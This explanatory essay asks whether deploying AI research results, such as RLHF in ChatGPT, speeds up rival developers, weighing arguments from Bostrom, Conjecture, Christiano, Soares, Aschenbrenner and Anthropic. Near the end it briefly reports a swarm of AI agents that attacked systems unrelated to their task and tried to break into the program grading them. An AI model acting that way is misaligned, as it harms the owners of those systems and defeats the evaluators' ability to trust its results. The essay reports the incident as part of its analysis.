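# Does deploying an AI research result speed up rivals? Copying, returns to research, and the limits of talent and chips

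## What deployment can give away, and what it means to speed up a rival

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models learn a good deal from one another, partly from the products they sell. When one developer sells a model improved by a new method, its competitors can see that the method is profitable. They may also work out how it was done, and may find investors more willing to back them. People disagree about how much this speeds up competitors and whether it speeds up AI as a whole. The disagreement is sharper because some of the people who make these findings worry about the dangers of advanced AI, and a finding meant to make a model better behaved can also make it more useful and easier to sell.

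### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability that any developer has reached. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different network structure or a better way to choose training data, and with experiments to test them. The think tank IFP, in a 2026 report on automating AI research, describes this work as a mix of software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Experiments can be large, and the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts single test runs in one current line of research at 10,000 to 100,000 hours of chip time.

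The large training run comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer first collects and cleans the data, then "pre-trains" the model on billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In Lambert's example, a large base model from Meta received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant breeding. A model of the same size, after further training, answered in two sentences.

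Developers call that further training post-training. It usually takes less compute (computing power) than pre-training, but its share is growing and it can change a model a great deal. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised one small model's average score on a set of common tests from 35 to 48 by updating little except the post-training. Last, the developer joins the model to other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content, and releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that assembling the data, staff and compute for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

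Few companies can do this. In late 2026 the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Baidu also compete. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 main models released by the four American companies between January and mid-November. The lead also changes often. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

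### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented dispute about deployment concerns a post-training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. RLHF is useful for the many tasks where nobody can write down a formula for the reward. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this worked for video games and simulated robots. Contractors judged pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of judgements was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip.

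OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' answers. The contractors preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and Lambert credits RLHF with making its success possible, though RLHF is now one of several components of post-training.

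### Results, techniques and degrees of deployment

Ouyang and colleagues produced a research result, which is a finding that lets a developer build a better model, or the same model with less work or compute. The technique is the know-how behind it, such as how to instruct the contractors and how to stop the model from exploiting errors in the predicted reward. A rival can learn the result without the technique, and can lack part of the technique even after reading the papers, because Lambert remarks that there is still no firmly established best practice for training the model that predicts preferences.

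Deployment here means giving outside users access to a model that uses a research result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts a company's use of its own model as deployment, but here internal use is the baseline for comparison because it gives outsiders nothing directly. Outside access comes in three broad degrees. A closed product, such as a chat website, lets people type questions and read answers. A paid interface (an API) lets customers' software send queries in bulk. Released weights let anyone download the model and run or modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

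*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a finer scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still takes it as a starting point. The scale allows for staged release and for access limited to vetted users. OpenAI released its model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names: Fable 5.2 for everyone, and Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards, for organisations that pass a check. None of the eight models on TecAdmin's list for that month is available for download, although Baidu published the weights of a model in November. The developer does not always decide how open a release is. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers for a time before releasing the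 weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

A developer can decide separately whether to deploy a model and whether to publish the materials that help outsiders rebuild it. Solaiman's list of these materials includes a technical paper, the training code and the training settings. Google described its image generator Imagen publicly but kept the system closed. A company can also sell a model without publishing anything about its training.

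### Four things that a rival may gain

Rivals can benefit just from learning that a method works. A research group that doubts a method will put few people on it, and a working example can end the doubt. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. In that case, the first proof came from a paper. A product also shows that the method works at full scale and at a price customers will pay. Rivals who never doubted the method gain little from such proof.

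Rivals learn the technique more slowly. Outsiders can infer some facts about a model by querying it. Solaiman notes that the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the paid interface. But querying reveals little about how the developer trained the model, so rivals depend more on papers, published code and people who change jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), adds that copying takes time and effort even when the idea is freely available, so its originator has an effective monopoly for a while.

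A rival can also copy some of a deployed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, and it notes that the method also works on closed models. The rival does not need to understand how the original model acquired its abilities. But distillation requires a model that already has those abilities, so it cannot by itself take anyone past the frontier.

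Finally, a successful product shows that a market exists. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, a figure one commenter cited under Christiano's post. Such news reaches investors and executives who could not follow a technical paper, and the money it attracts can go to any company in the field, including the one that deployed. But Bostrom points to an old argument in economics that firms invest less in research when they cannot keep the profits from it, so a field where everyone copies quickly might attract less money for new work.

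ChatGPT shows why it helps to distinguish the four. Ouyang and colleagues had publicly described the training method months before the launch, so the launch can't have given away much of the basic technique. It mostly added evidence of demand, though people disagree about how much of that demand came from RLHF and how much from a free and convenient chat window.

How much a rival gains depends on the degree of deployment, roughly as follows.

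| Degree | Proof that it works | Technique | Model to learn from | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Rumours at most | Leaks and departing staff | None | No direct evidence |
| Closed product | Yes | Hints | Outputs, in small amounts | Visible demand |
| Paid interface | Yes | More hints, from systematic queries | Outputs in bulk, within the seller's limits | Visible demand and prices |
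| Released weights | Yes | The model's structure, though not always its training | The model itself | Demand that rivals can serve with the same model |

### The gap and the date

"Speeding up a rival" can mean shrinking the gap between leader and follower, or helping the first developer to reach some capability get there sooner. Bostrom treats these as separate effects of openness, and a small example shows that either can occur alone.

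Suppose that if developer A kept a certain result to itself, it would reach some capability in month 24 and developer B would reach it in month 30. If A instead deploys the result and B copies enough to save three months, B gets there in month 27. The gap halves, but the capability still first appears in month 24, because B's copying does nothing to speed up A. Now suppose B copies nothing, but the product's success brings in money that saves each company two months. A then gets there in month 22 and B in month 28, so the capability appears two months earlier and the gap stays at six months.

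In general, if deployment saves A a number of months *s*<sub>A</sub> and saves B a number *s*<sub>B</sub>, then

new gap = old gap − (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>).

The gap depends on the difference between the two savings, while the date depends only on *s*<sub>A</sub> as long as A stays ahead. If B saved eight months and A none, B would arrive first, in month 22, but the date would be only two months earlier. Copying can also move the date indirectly, if B builds on what it copied and A then learns from B, or if A hurries because B has drawn close.

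Distillation is close to a pure case of a smaller gap. The best illustration of an earlier date without a smaller gap involves no deployment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI, according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV's site. IFP warns that a leading company that automates its research could open a growing gap between the models it uses internally and those available to the public.

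The two outcomes could also do different kinds of harm. An earlier date would leave everyone less time to prepare, while a smaller gap would make it harder for the leader to stop. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If competitors are close behind, it may have to choose between doing that work and keeping its lead. A milder version of this dilemma arose in November 2026, when Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because, he said, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

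These savings are all measured against what would have happened without the deployment. If B was a month away from the same discovery, A's product saved B at most about a month of work on it. Saving a month on one result doesn't always bring the capability a month closer, because B may be waiting for something else.

### What holds progress back

A shortage of ideas, chips or money can limit a developer's progress. Progress is research-bound when good ideas and people able to find them are scarce. It is compute-bound when developers lack chips for training and experiments. A developer is short of money when researchers and chips are available but it cannot afford them.

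What a rival can use depends on what it is short of. A rival limited by research gains most from the technique, and money helps it only to the extent that it can hire people who find good ideas. A rival short of money may gain most from another company's commercial success, which helps it raise funds. A rival short of chips may know the technique but be unable to run it, and new funds help only if they can buy chips. Some results ease a chip shortage, though, by getting more out of each chip. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion on the instructions that OpenAI's customers were sending, and the smaller model needs far less compute to run.

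IFP describes both talent and compute as scarce at frontier companies. The test runs that Lambert describes show one reason these shortages overlap, since an idea is of little use until someone tries it, and that takes chips. The balance between the two shortages can also shift as knowledge spreads. Bostrom argues that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computation and data. An advantage in either is harder to copy from a product. A separate question is how far each result makes the next one easier to find, which economists call the returns to research.

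## The case that deployment speeds up rivals

Some people who fear advanced AI think that any developer who shares their fear should be slow to deploy. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A deployed product shows rivals that a result works and gives away part of the technique.
2. Its success draws investment into the field, and the money brings in new competitors.
3. Rivals therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner than they would have otherwise, and closer behind the leader.
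4. Developers in a close race spend less time on safety, because whoever stops to work on it falls behind.

### Bostrom on openness

Five years before ChatGPT, Bostrom gave a detailed account of why a close race is dangerous. He was writing about openness, by which he mainly meant promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights. That goes well beyond selling access to a model, so his analysis applies to deployment only to the extent that a product reveals the same things.

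If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers can build systems near the state of the art, and small groups may gain the most. When groups keep all their work secret, each has to make every discovery itself, so a group twice the size of another has more than twice its chance of winning. If they share their results instead, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea to what everyone already knows, and Bostrom thinks a group's chance of winning then rises only in proportion to its size.

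When many developers are competing, it is risky for the leader to pause, as in Bostrom's example of a developer that needs six more months for safety work. It is also risky to use a safety method that weakens the AI. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that for a while as it looked for a better method or negotiated limits with everyone else, but one with a rival close behind could lose its lead by doing the same.

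He adds that a large enough pool of competitors will probably include at least one that is willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. As an illustration, if each competitor independently has a one in ten chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one of three competitors is reckless is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. With ten competitors, it is 65 per cent.

Bostrom expects a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on how fast AI advances, so he worries mainly about the gap between developers and much less about timing. He does think a faster pace would hurt safety work in particular, because safety researchers are likely to share their findings anyway and would gain less from further openness than everyone else.

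Bostrom thinks the effects of openness depend on what is shared. Publishing science and source code tightens the race. Openness about capabilities may tighten it too, but it also gives governments and the public time to prepare. This mixed verdict bears most directly on deployment, because a product launch is almost by definition openness about capabilities. Bostrom sees openness about safety techniques as plainly good, provided it doesn't spill over much into other kinds of openness, a condition that makes RLHF a hard case. He also welcomes openness about goals, since competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners.

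Bostrom acknowledges substantial benefits of openness. More people get to use existing technology cheaply, and a small group is less likely to monopolise what advanced AI produces. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety work. This matters because developers get more objective feedback about what their AI can do than about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety. Early openness may also have little downside, because information released long before the final stage of the race would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore start out open and close up later. But Bostrom points out that a policy the developer can reverse does not guarantee that it will share the benefits.

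### Conjecture's answer to two excuses

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, came out less than three months after ChatGPT, partly in reply to Christiano's defence of RLHF. It addressed people who see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. It argued that, for them, speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad, though extreme circumstances might require it.

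One common excuse is that others would soon do the same work. Christiano had written that RLHF mattered little to the usefulness of models at the time, because simpler methods did nearly as well. He added that someone else was increasingly certain to develop it. Conjecture replied that this excuse assumes an efficient market in ideas. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that looked obvious to one of them might have gone unused for a long time.

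Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large later effects. Its essay includes a graph of two exponential curves, one slightly ahead of the other, and a line marking the first lethal AGI. The graph supports a weaker conclusion than the one Conjecture draws. Suppose capability doubles every year and one result immediately raises it by 10 per cent. Every later level then arrives about seven weeks sooner, whether the result comes in the first year or the tenth. The vertical distance between the curves keeps growing, but the horizontal distance, which is the time lost, stays at seven weeks. An early gain would shorten the time further only if it raised the growth rate itself, for instance by attracting money and researchers that would otherwise have come later.

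Conjecture also worries that if every safety researcher excuses a small contribution in this way, the contributions add up. They do add up when they speed up different results. But when several people are ready to produce the same result, removing one of them changes little, as Christiano argued.

The second excuse concerns an overhang, meaning abilities that existing models could show but nobody has yet drawn out. Christiano feared that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer, and that progress would then be more abrupt once they noticed. Conjecture answered that drawing out a hidden ability and discovering a new one are in practice the same activity, and that both bring the danger closer. Nobody can say in advance which abilities are safe in which model. A trick that is harmless in one model may be harmful in its successor, and developers will build it into the successor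 sooner if they know about it sooner.

Conjecture's evidence is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known. Developers then began training models to reason this way, and the models became considerably more capable. If that account is right, companies can overlook a valuable result for years even when they would profit from it, which weakens the argument that rivals would soon have found it anyway. But Conjecture does not measure the delay, and chain-of-thought is much easier to copy than most of what goes into training a model, because a single example shows the basic method.

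Conjecture concludes that the case for work that makes AI more capable should be overwhelming before anyone acts on it. Its reasons are that money, prestige and publications all reward such work, so people will find arguments for it more readily than arguments against it, and that one group can go ahead without anyone else's consent. A reader can accept this standard of proof and still think a typical deployment has a small effect, because the standard doesn't measure how many months a rival gains.

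### Anthropic and the first Claude

Anthropic once acted on this view. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also said that it generally did not publish research meant to make models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. It did publish methods for making models better behaved, including work on RLHF, and it acknowledged that such methods often have commercial value.

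According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Dario Amodei held back Anthropic's model because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the hype and investment he had hoped to avoid followed anyway. TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected it was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

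Both sides can cite this episode. Someone who feared a race would have predicted the reaction to ChatGPT, though how much of the later spending it caused is disputed. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a public Claude to prompt it. If releasing Claude first would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint delayed that effect by about three months. A developer that holds back alone can delay the effect only until another developer releases something similar.

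Outsiders disagreed about Anthropic's policy. In a comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a copy of the company's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at it, so as not to speed up the race. The reader objected that Claude seemed to be ahead of other public models when it came out. This evidence of a policy is second-hand, and the essay contains no promise to stay behind.

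Whatever its policy was, Anthropic did not stay behind its rivals. By TIME's account, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public system when it appeared in March 2024. The company relied instead on a pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), says the third version of that pledge dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. His list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place."

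Amodei now defends leading the field but grants much of the case against it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a company can pull others towards better safety practices more strongly when it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that races in order to set an example causes others both to follow the example and to race. He thinks this is a bad trade if the example falls far short of what safety requires.

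Anthropic's record gives some idea of how long a company can delay a release under competition. In February 2025 its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests even though rivals were hurrying out models and he was closing a large funding round, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful because of market pressure. So a leader in a close race could delay by a week, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that it could delay by six. Both delays are far shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example.

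Along with the November delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic cited safety and security, whereas its 2022 policy came from worry about how a release would affect everyone else. Amodei now doubts that slowing down in those years would have achieved much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers about the dangers that matter, and compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, losing a month in 2023 did far less harm than losing one now would.

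### Aschenbrenner on algorithmic secrets

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that stealing the leading American companies' algorithmic secrets would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

The estimate rests on Aschenbrenner's figure for improvements in algorithms, about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold every year. A developer whose algorithms are *y* years ahead can therefore match a rival that has 10<sup>0.5*y*</sup> times as much compute, or 10 times as much with a two-year lead and 100 times as much with a four-year lead. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default, if they could keep their secrets. He guessed that American export controls on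 chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers about threefold, so leaking a year of progress would roughly cancel the effect of the controls.

He thought some secrets might be worth more than any amount of compute. Developers were running short of training text, and he believed that even a much larger cluster would not produce a better model without a new method. He also wanted a long lead, writing that one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making advanced AI safe but one or two months would leave none.

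The long lead did not materialise. Amodei says the American lead over China is usually at most six to twelve months. If the whole gap came from algorithms, it would be worth a factor of roughly two to three in compute on Aschenbrenner's trend. Leaked secrets, which Aschenbrenner warned about, would explain the short lead, but Chinese researchers making the discoveries themselves would explain it equally well. Amodei partly took the second view of the Chinese company DeepSeek in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* in early 2025. He credited it with some important innovations, described its low costs as part of an existing trend, and said it might now be among the few companies able to train frontier models.

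Aschenbrenner's argument gives less support to holding back products than it may seem to. He described leaks through hacking, loose talk at parties and staff whom rivals could hire away, and his remedy was to vet people and secure computers. He pointed out that trading firms use their secrets every day and still keep them, though they are just as easy to carry away. Anthropic has since built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar ones to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). If techniques mostly escape through hacking, talk and hiring, a developer that withholds a product but guards its research poorly protects very little.

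### What has to be true

Deploying a result speeds up rivals only if they can copy it quickly and would not soon have found it themselves. Let *d* be the number of months a rival would have needed to find the result on its own, and *c* the number it needs to copy the result after deployment. Deployment then saves the rival at most *d* − *c* months on that result, and nothing if *c* is larger than *d*. On Conjecture's account, rivals would have needed years to find chain-of-thought prompting but could copy it very quickly. For a chatbot in 2022, *d* was about three months for OpenAI, though perhaps much longer for companies that had not started on one.

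The rival also needs the people and chips to use what it has copied. New investment can supply them only by adding researchers and chips to the field or by moving them to the rival from elsewhere.

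## The case that deployment makes little difference, or does good

Some defenders of deployment think it hardly speeds rivals up, either because they would soon have found the result themselves or because they lack the researchers and chips to use it. Others accept that it may bring dangerous AI somewhat closer but think the benefits are worth the risk.

### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and his 2023 essay defends that work against the charge that it hastened dangerous AI. He argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who work on AI, and that making it more capable is not their aim. He also argues that simultaneous effort has diminishing returns. People working on the same problems at once duplicate some of each other's work, so losing a few researchers slows progress by less than their share of the total effort.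 He therefore expects the capability gains that safety research produces as a by-product to be a small part of all progress.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, and the 2 per cent who work on safety each add as much to capability as any other researcher. If all the safety researchers stopped work, progress would slow by about 1 per cent, and a capability ten years away would arrive about five weeks later.

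That is an average over many projects, though, and a single result can matter far more. Christiano acknowledges that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation. RLHF may be such a case, since it went into the most successful AI product of its time. In the comments under his essay, he and a critic gave estimates of the speed-up from ChatGPT that ranged from one week to sixteen weeks.

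Christiano says that someone was always going to do RLHF. He believes that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement-learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thinks he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. If the industry had never adopted RLHF, Christiano thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

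The critic found the example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. The critic added that before ChatGPT, the only other company to start its own RLHF work was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone. The complaint is fair, because estimating how long rivals would have needed requires finding people who reached the method independently, which is hard when AI researchers change employers so often. For example, Geoffrey Irving, whose team finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019, later left for DeepMind.

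Nate Soares, who thinks that safety research often does more harm than good when it also makes AI more capable, offers a rule of thumb in *a note about differential technological development*. Mainstream research seldom makes a large difference, because someone else would probably have the same idea within months or years. Stranger research is less likely to bring AGI closer, but could bring it closer by more. If he is right, the likely effect of work on RLHF depends on when it was done. Most of the researchers Christiano talked to in 2017 thought RLHF impractical, but it had become mainstream by 2022, when OpenAI was selling models trained with it.

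People also disagree about how good the substitutes for RLHF were. OpenAI sold one model trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, then a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano said that head-to-head comparisons suggested a real but modest difference. His critic pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft used the next best method after RLHF, and the critic considered the product commercially unviable. Someone else replied that Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, citing the fact that it repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not.

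The Bing example depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods. The comparison between OpenAI's two models is stronger evidence, but it measures performance on ordinary tasks, which is a poor predictor of how a model responds to people trying to make it misbehave. Large companies worry a good deal about such people.

### What "sooner" is worth

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good for safety if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would have made no difference to AGI, because someone would have done it eventually.

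He is right, but a critic of deployment can say the same thing. If safety researchers benefit from having RLHF a year sooner, so do companies that sell chatbots. Let *b* be the benefit to safety of having a result one month sooner, and *h* the harm from the faster progress that comes with it. Moving the result forward by *m* months then has a net value of

*m* × (*b* − *h*).

If someone else would soon have found the result, *m* is small, which reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion. A project that is harmful on balance therefore does not become worthwhile just because others would have done the work anyway.

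Christiano could answer this if safety researchers gained more time than companies did. He says that his group did RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done it later, when it mattered. If so, safety researchers had the method years early, while companies got it about when they would have anyway. But he also says that his team refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then began applying it to products, so companies probably gained time too.

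The benefit to safety was also smaller than Christiano had hoped. He wanted RLHF to be a first step towards more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He expected these methods to start working on fairly small models, and he estimates he was off by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to do RLHF and worked meanwhile on methods better suited to small models. He calls this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact.

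Soares gives a reason to think that *h* is usually larger than *b*. Some safety work, such as observing how existing models behave, can be done in parallel, so it can go faster with more people. Other work is sequential, because each new theory depends on an earlier one and may even need a new generation of researchers. In his toy model, safety needs 25 years of sequential work and AGI is 26 years away. A project that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes 900 years' worth of parallel work.

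The example depends heavily on the loss being two years. A loss of sixteen weeks, the highest figure in the exchange about ChatGPT, would leave enough time for the sequential work. But many such losses could add up to two years, and nobody knows how much time there really is to spare. Soares bases his view on the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks important advances took individuals years of solitary thought. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, so he values a month in the early years less.

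### Scarce researchers and chips

Rivals may also be unable to act on what they learn. Suppose a successful product brings 10 per cent more spending into the field in a year when the supply of researchers and chips is fixed. Companies then bid against one another, which raises salaries and chip prices by 10 per cent without adding any research.

In practice some extra supply usually appears. Economists measure it by the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is *e*, a small increase in spending of *x* per cent raises the quantity by roughly

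*x* × *e* / (1 + *e*) per cent.

If the elasticity of supply is 0.25, 10 per cent more spending buys only 2 per cent more talent or chips, and higher prices absorb the other 8. Supply tends to become more elastic over time, because high salaries attract students and high chip prices lead companies to build factories. The same increase in spending may therefore buy much more after five years.

A limited supply of researchers and chips does more to keep deployment from speeding up AI progress overall than to preserve the leader's lead. Even when the total supply is fixed, a rival with new funds can hire researchers away from the leader or outbid it for chips, which slows the leader down as the rival speeds up.

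A shortage of researchers and chips limits what a company can gain from new money more than what it can gain from copying a technique, because copying saves its researchers the work of finding the technique themselves. But the company still has to take people and chips off other projects to rebuild and test what it has copied. Suppose a rival has 100 researchers, and would have spent 60 researcher-months finding a technique but can copy it in 20. It saves 40 researcher-months, or about 12 days of the whole team's time. It gains much more than that only if the rest of its work couldn't proceed without the technique.

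### Abilities held back

Christiano thinks that holding results back also does harm, by creating the overhang that Conjecture disputed. In his view, ChatGPT had such an effect because of a large gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do. He says that gap was going to close sooner or later, probably with the release of GPT-4 if not before. The longer it had stayed open, the more abruptly everyone would have noticed what the models could do.

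He applies the same reasoning to spending. He would much rather see the training run for a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If companies are already spending nearly as much as they can afford, nobody can suddenly spend ten times as much.

Suppose that models reach a new level every six months and that level 4, due in month 24, is dangerous. If companies release each model when they finish it, the public sees level 1 in month 6 and has 18 months to prepare. If they all wait until month 18 to release anything, investment comes later and level 4 might not arrive until month 27. The danger then comes three months later, but the public has only nine months to prepare instead of 18. Soares would care most about the three-month delay, and Christiano about the nine months of lost preparation.

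This requires development to speed up once the restraint ends. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers a policy that limits training compute. Such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely return to where it would have been. One company's decision to withhold a product can end suddenly, because a competitor may release something similar at any time. But the field has less to catch up on, because everyone else has kept working, as OpenAI did while Anthropic held back Claude.

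The better-known version of this argument is about hardware. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Progress might then be extremely fast for a while, and safety researchers would have less time with the most advanced models.

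The article finds that similar jumps are uncommon in other technologies. Land speed records showed something like one, but it did not last. The United States Navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar, though the navies of the other great powers did not, and the causes seem to have been different. A commenter on AI Impacts' site objected that the bottleneck in most of these fields was research on the technology itself, whereas in AI it may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical cases. But the hardware argument applies much more to a ban on training than to withholding a product, because a developer that sells nothing can still use its chips for research.

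### Learning from models in use

Christiano also argues that researchers cannot study how a safety method fails until they have a working version of it. He says most people will not take an interest in the deeper flaws of RLHF if nobody has yet implemented it or seen them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He adds that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. So he cites the value of studying models as a reason to slow down now, even though he thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little.

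Soares doubts that many more researchers will turn to safety once dangerous systems are near and visible, as some people hope. Even if they did, he thinks it would be too late for safety work that has to be done in sequence. Little time would remain, because several developers are likely to make the same discoveries at about the same time, many of the important ideas will already be public, and some people will convince themselves that it is safe to continue.

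Neither Christiano's argument nor Amodei's requires a developer to sell anything. One of the two developments that changed Amodei's mind in 2026 was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading their performance. Since they were being graded, this probably happened during a test or training. Public use exposes a model to a much wider range of requests, including hostile ones, and lets independent researchers examine it. A developer can get part of that benefit by giving access to only a few outsiders.

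### The race to the top

Amodei defends competing at the front as a "race to the top". In his November essay, he explains that this means showing that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that others come under pressure to do the same. He does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports on risks help the public oversee the industry.

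His most concrete example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of its importance.

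A good test came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees and who check safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. That is quick imitation, although OpenAI had just had the swarm incident and may have wanted outside checks for its own reasons. Mowshowitz says that the companies have since let evaluators in but have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

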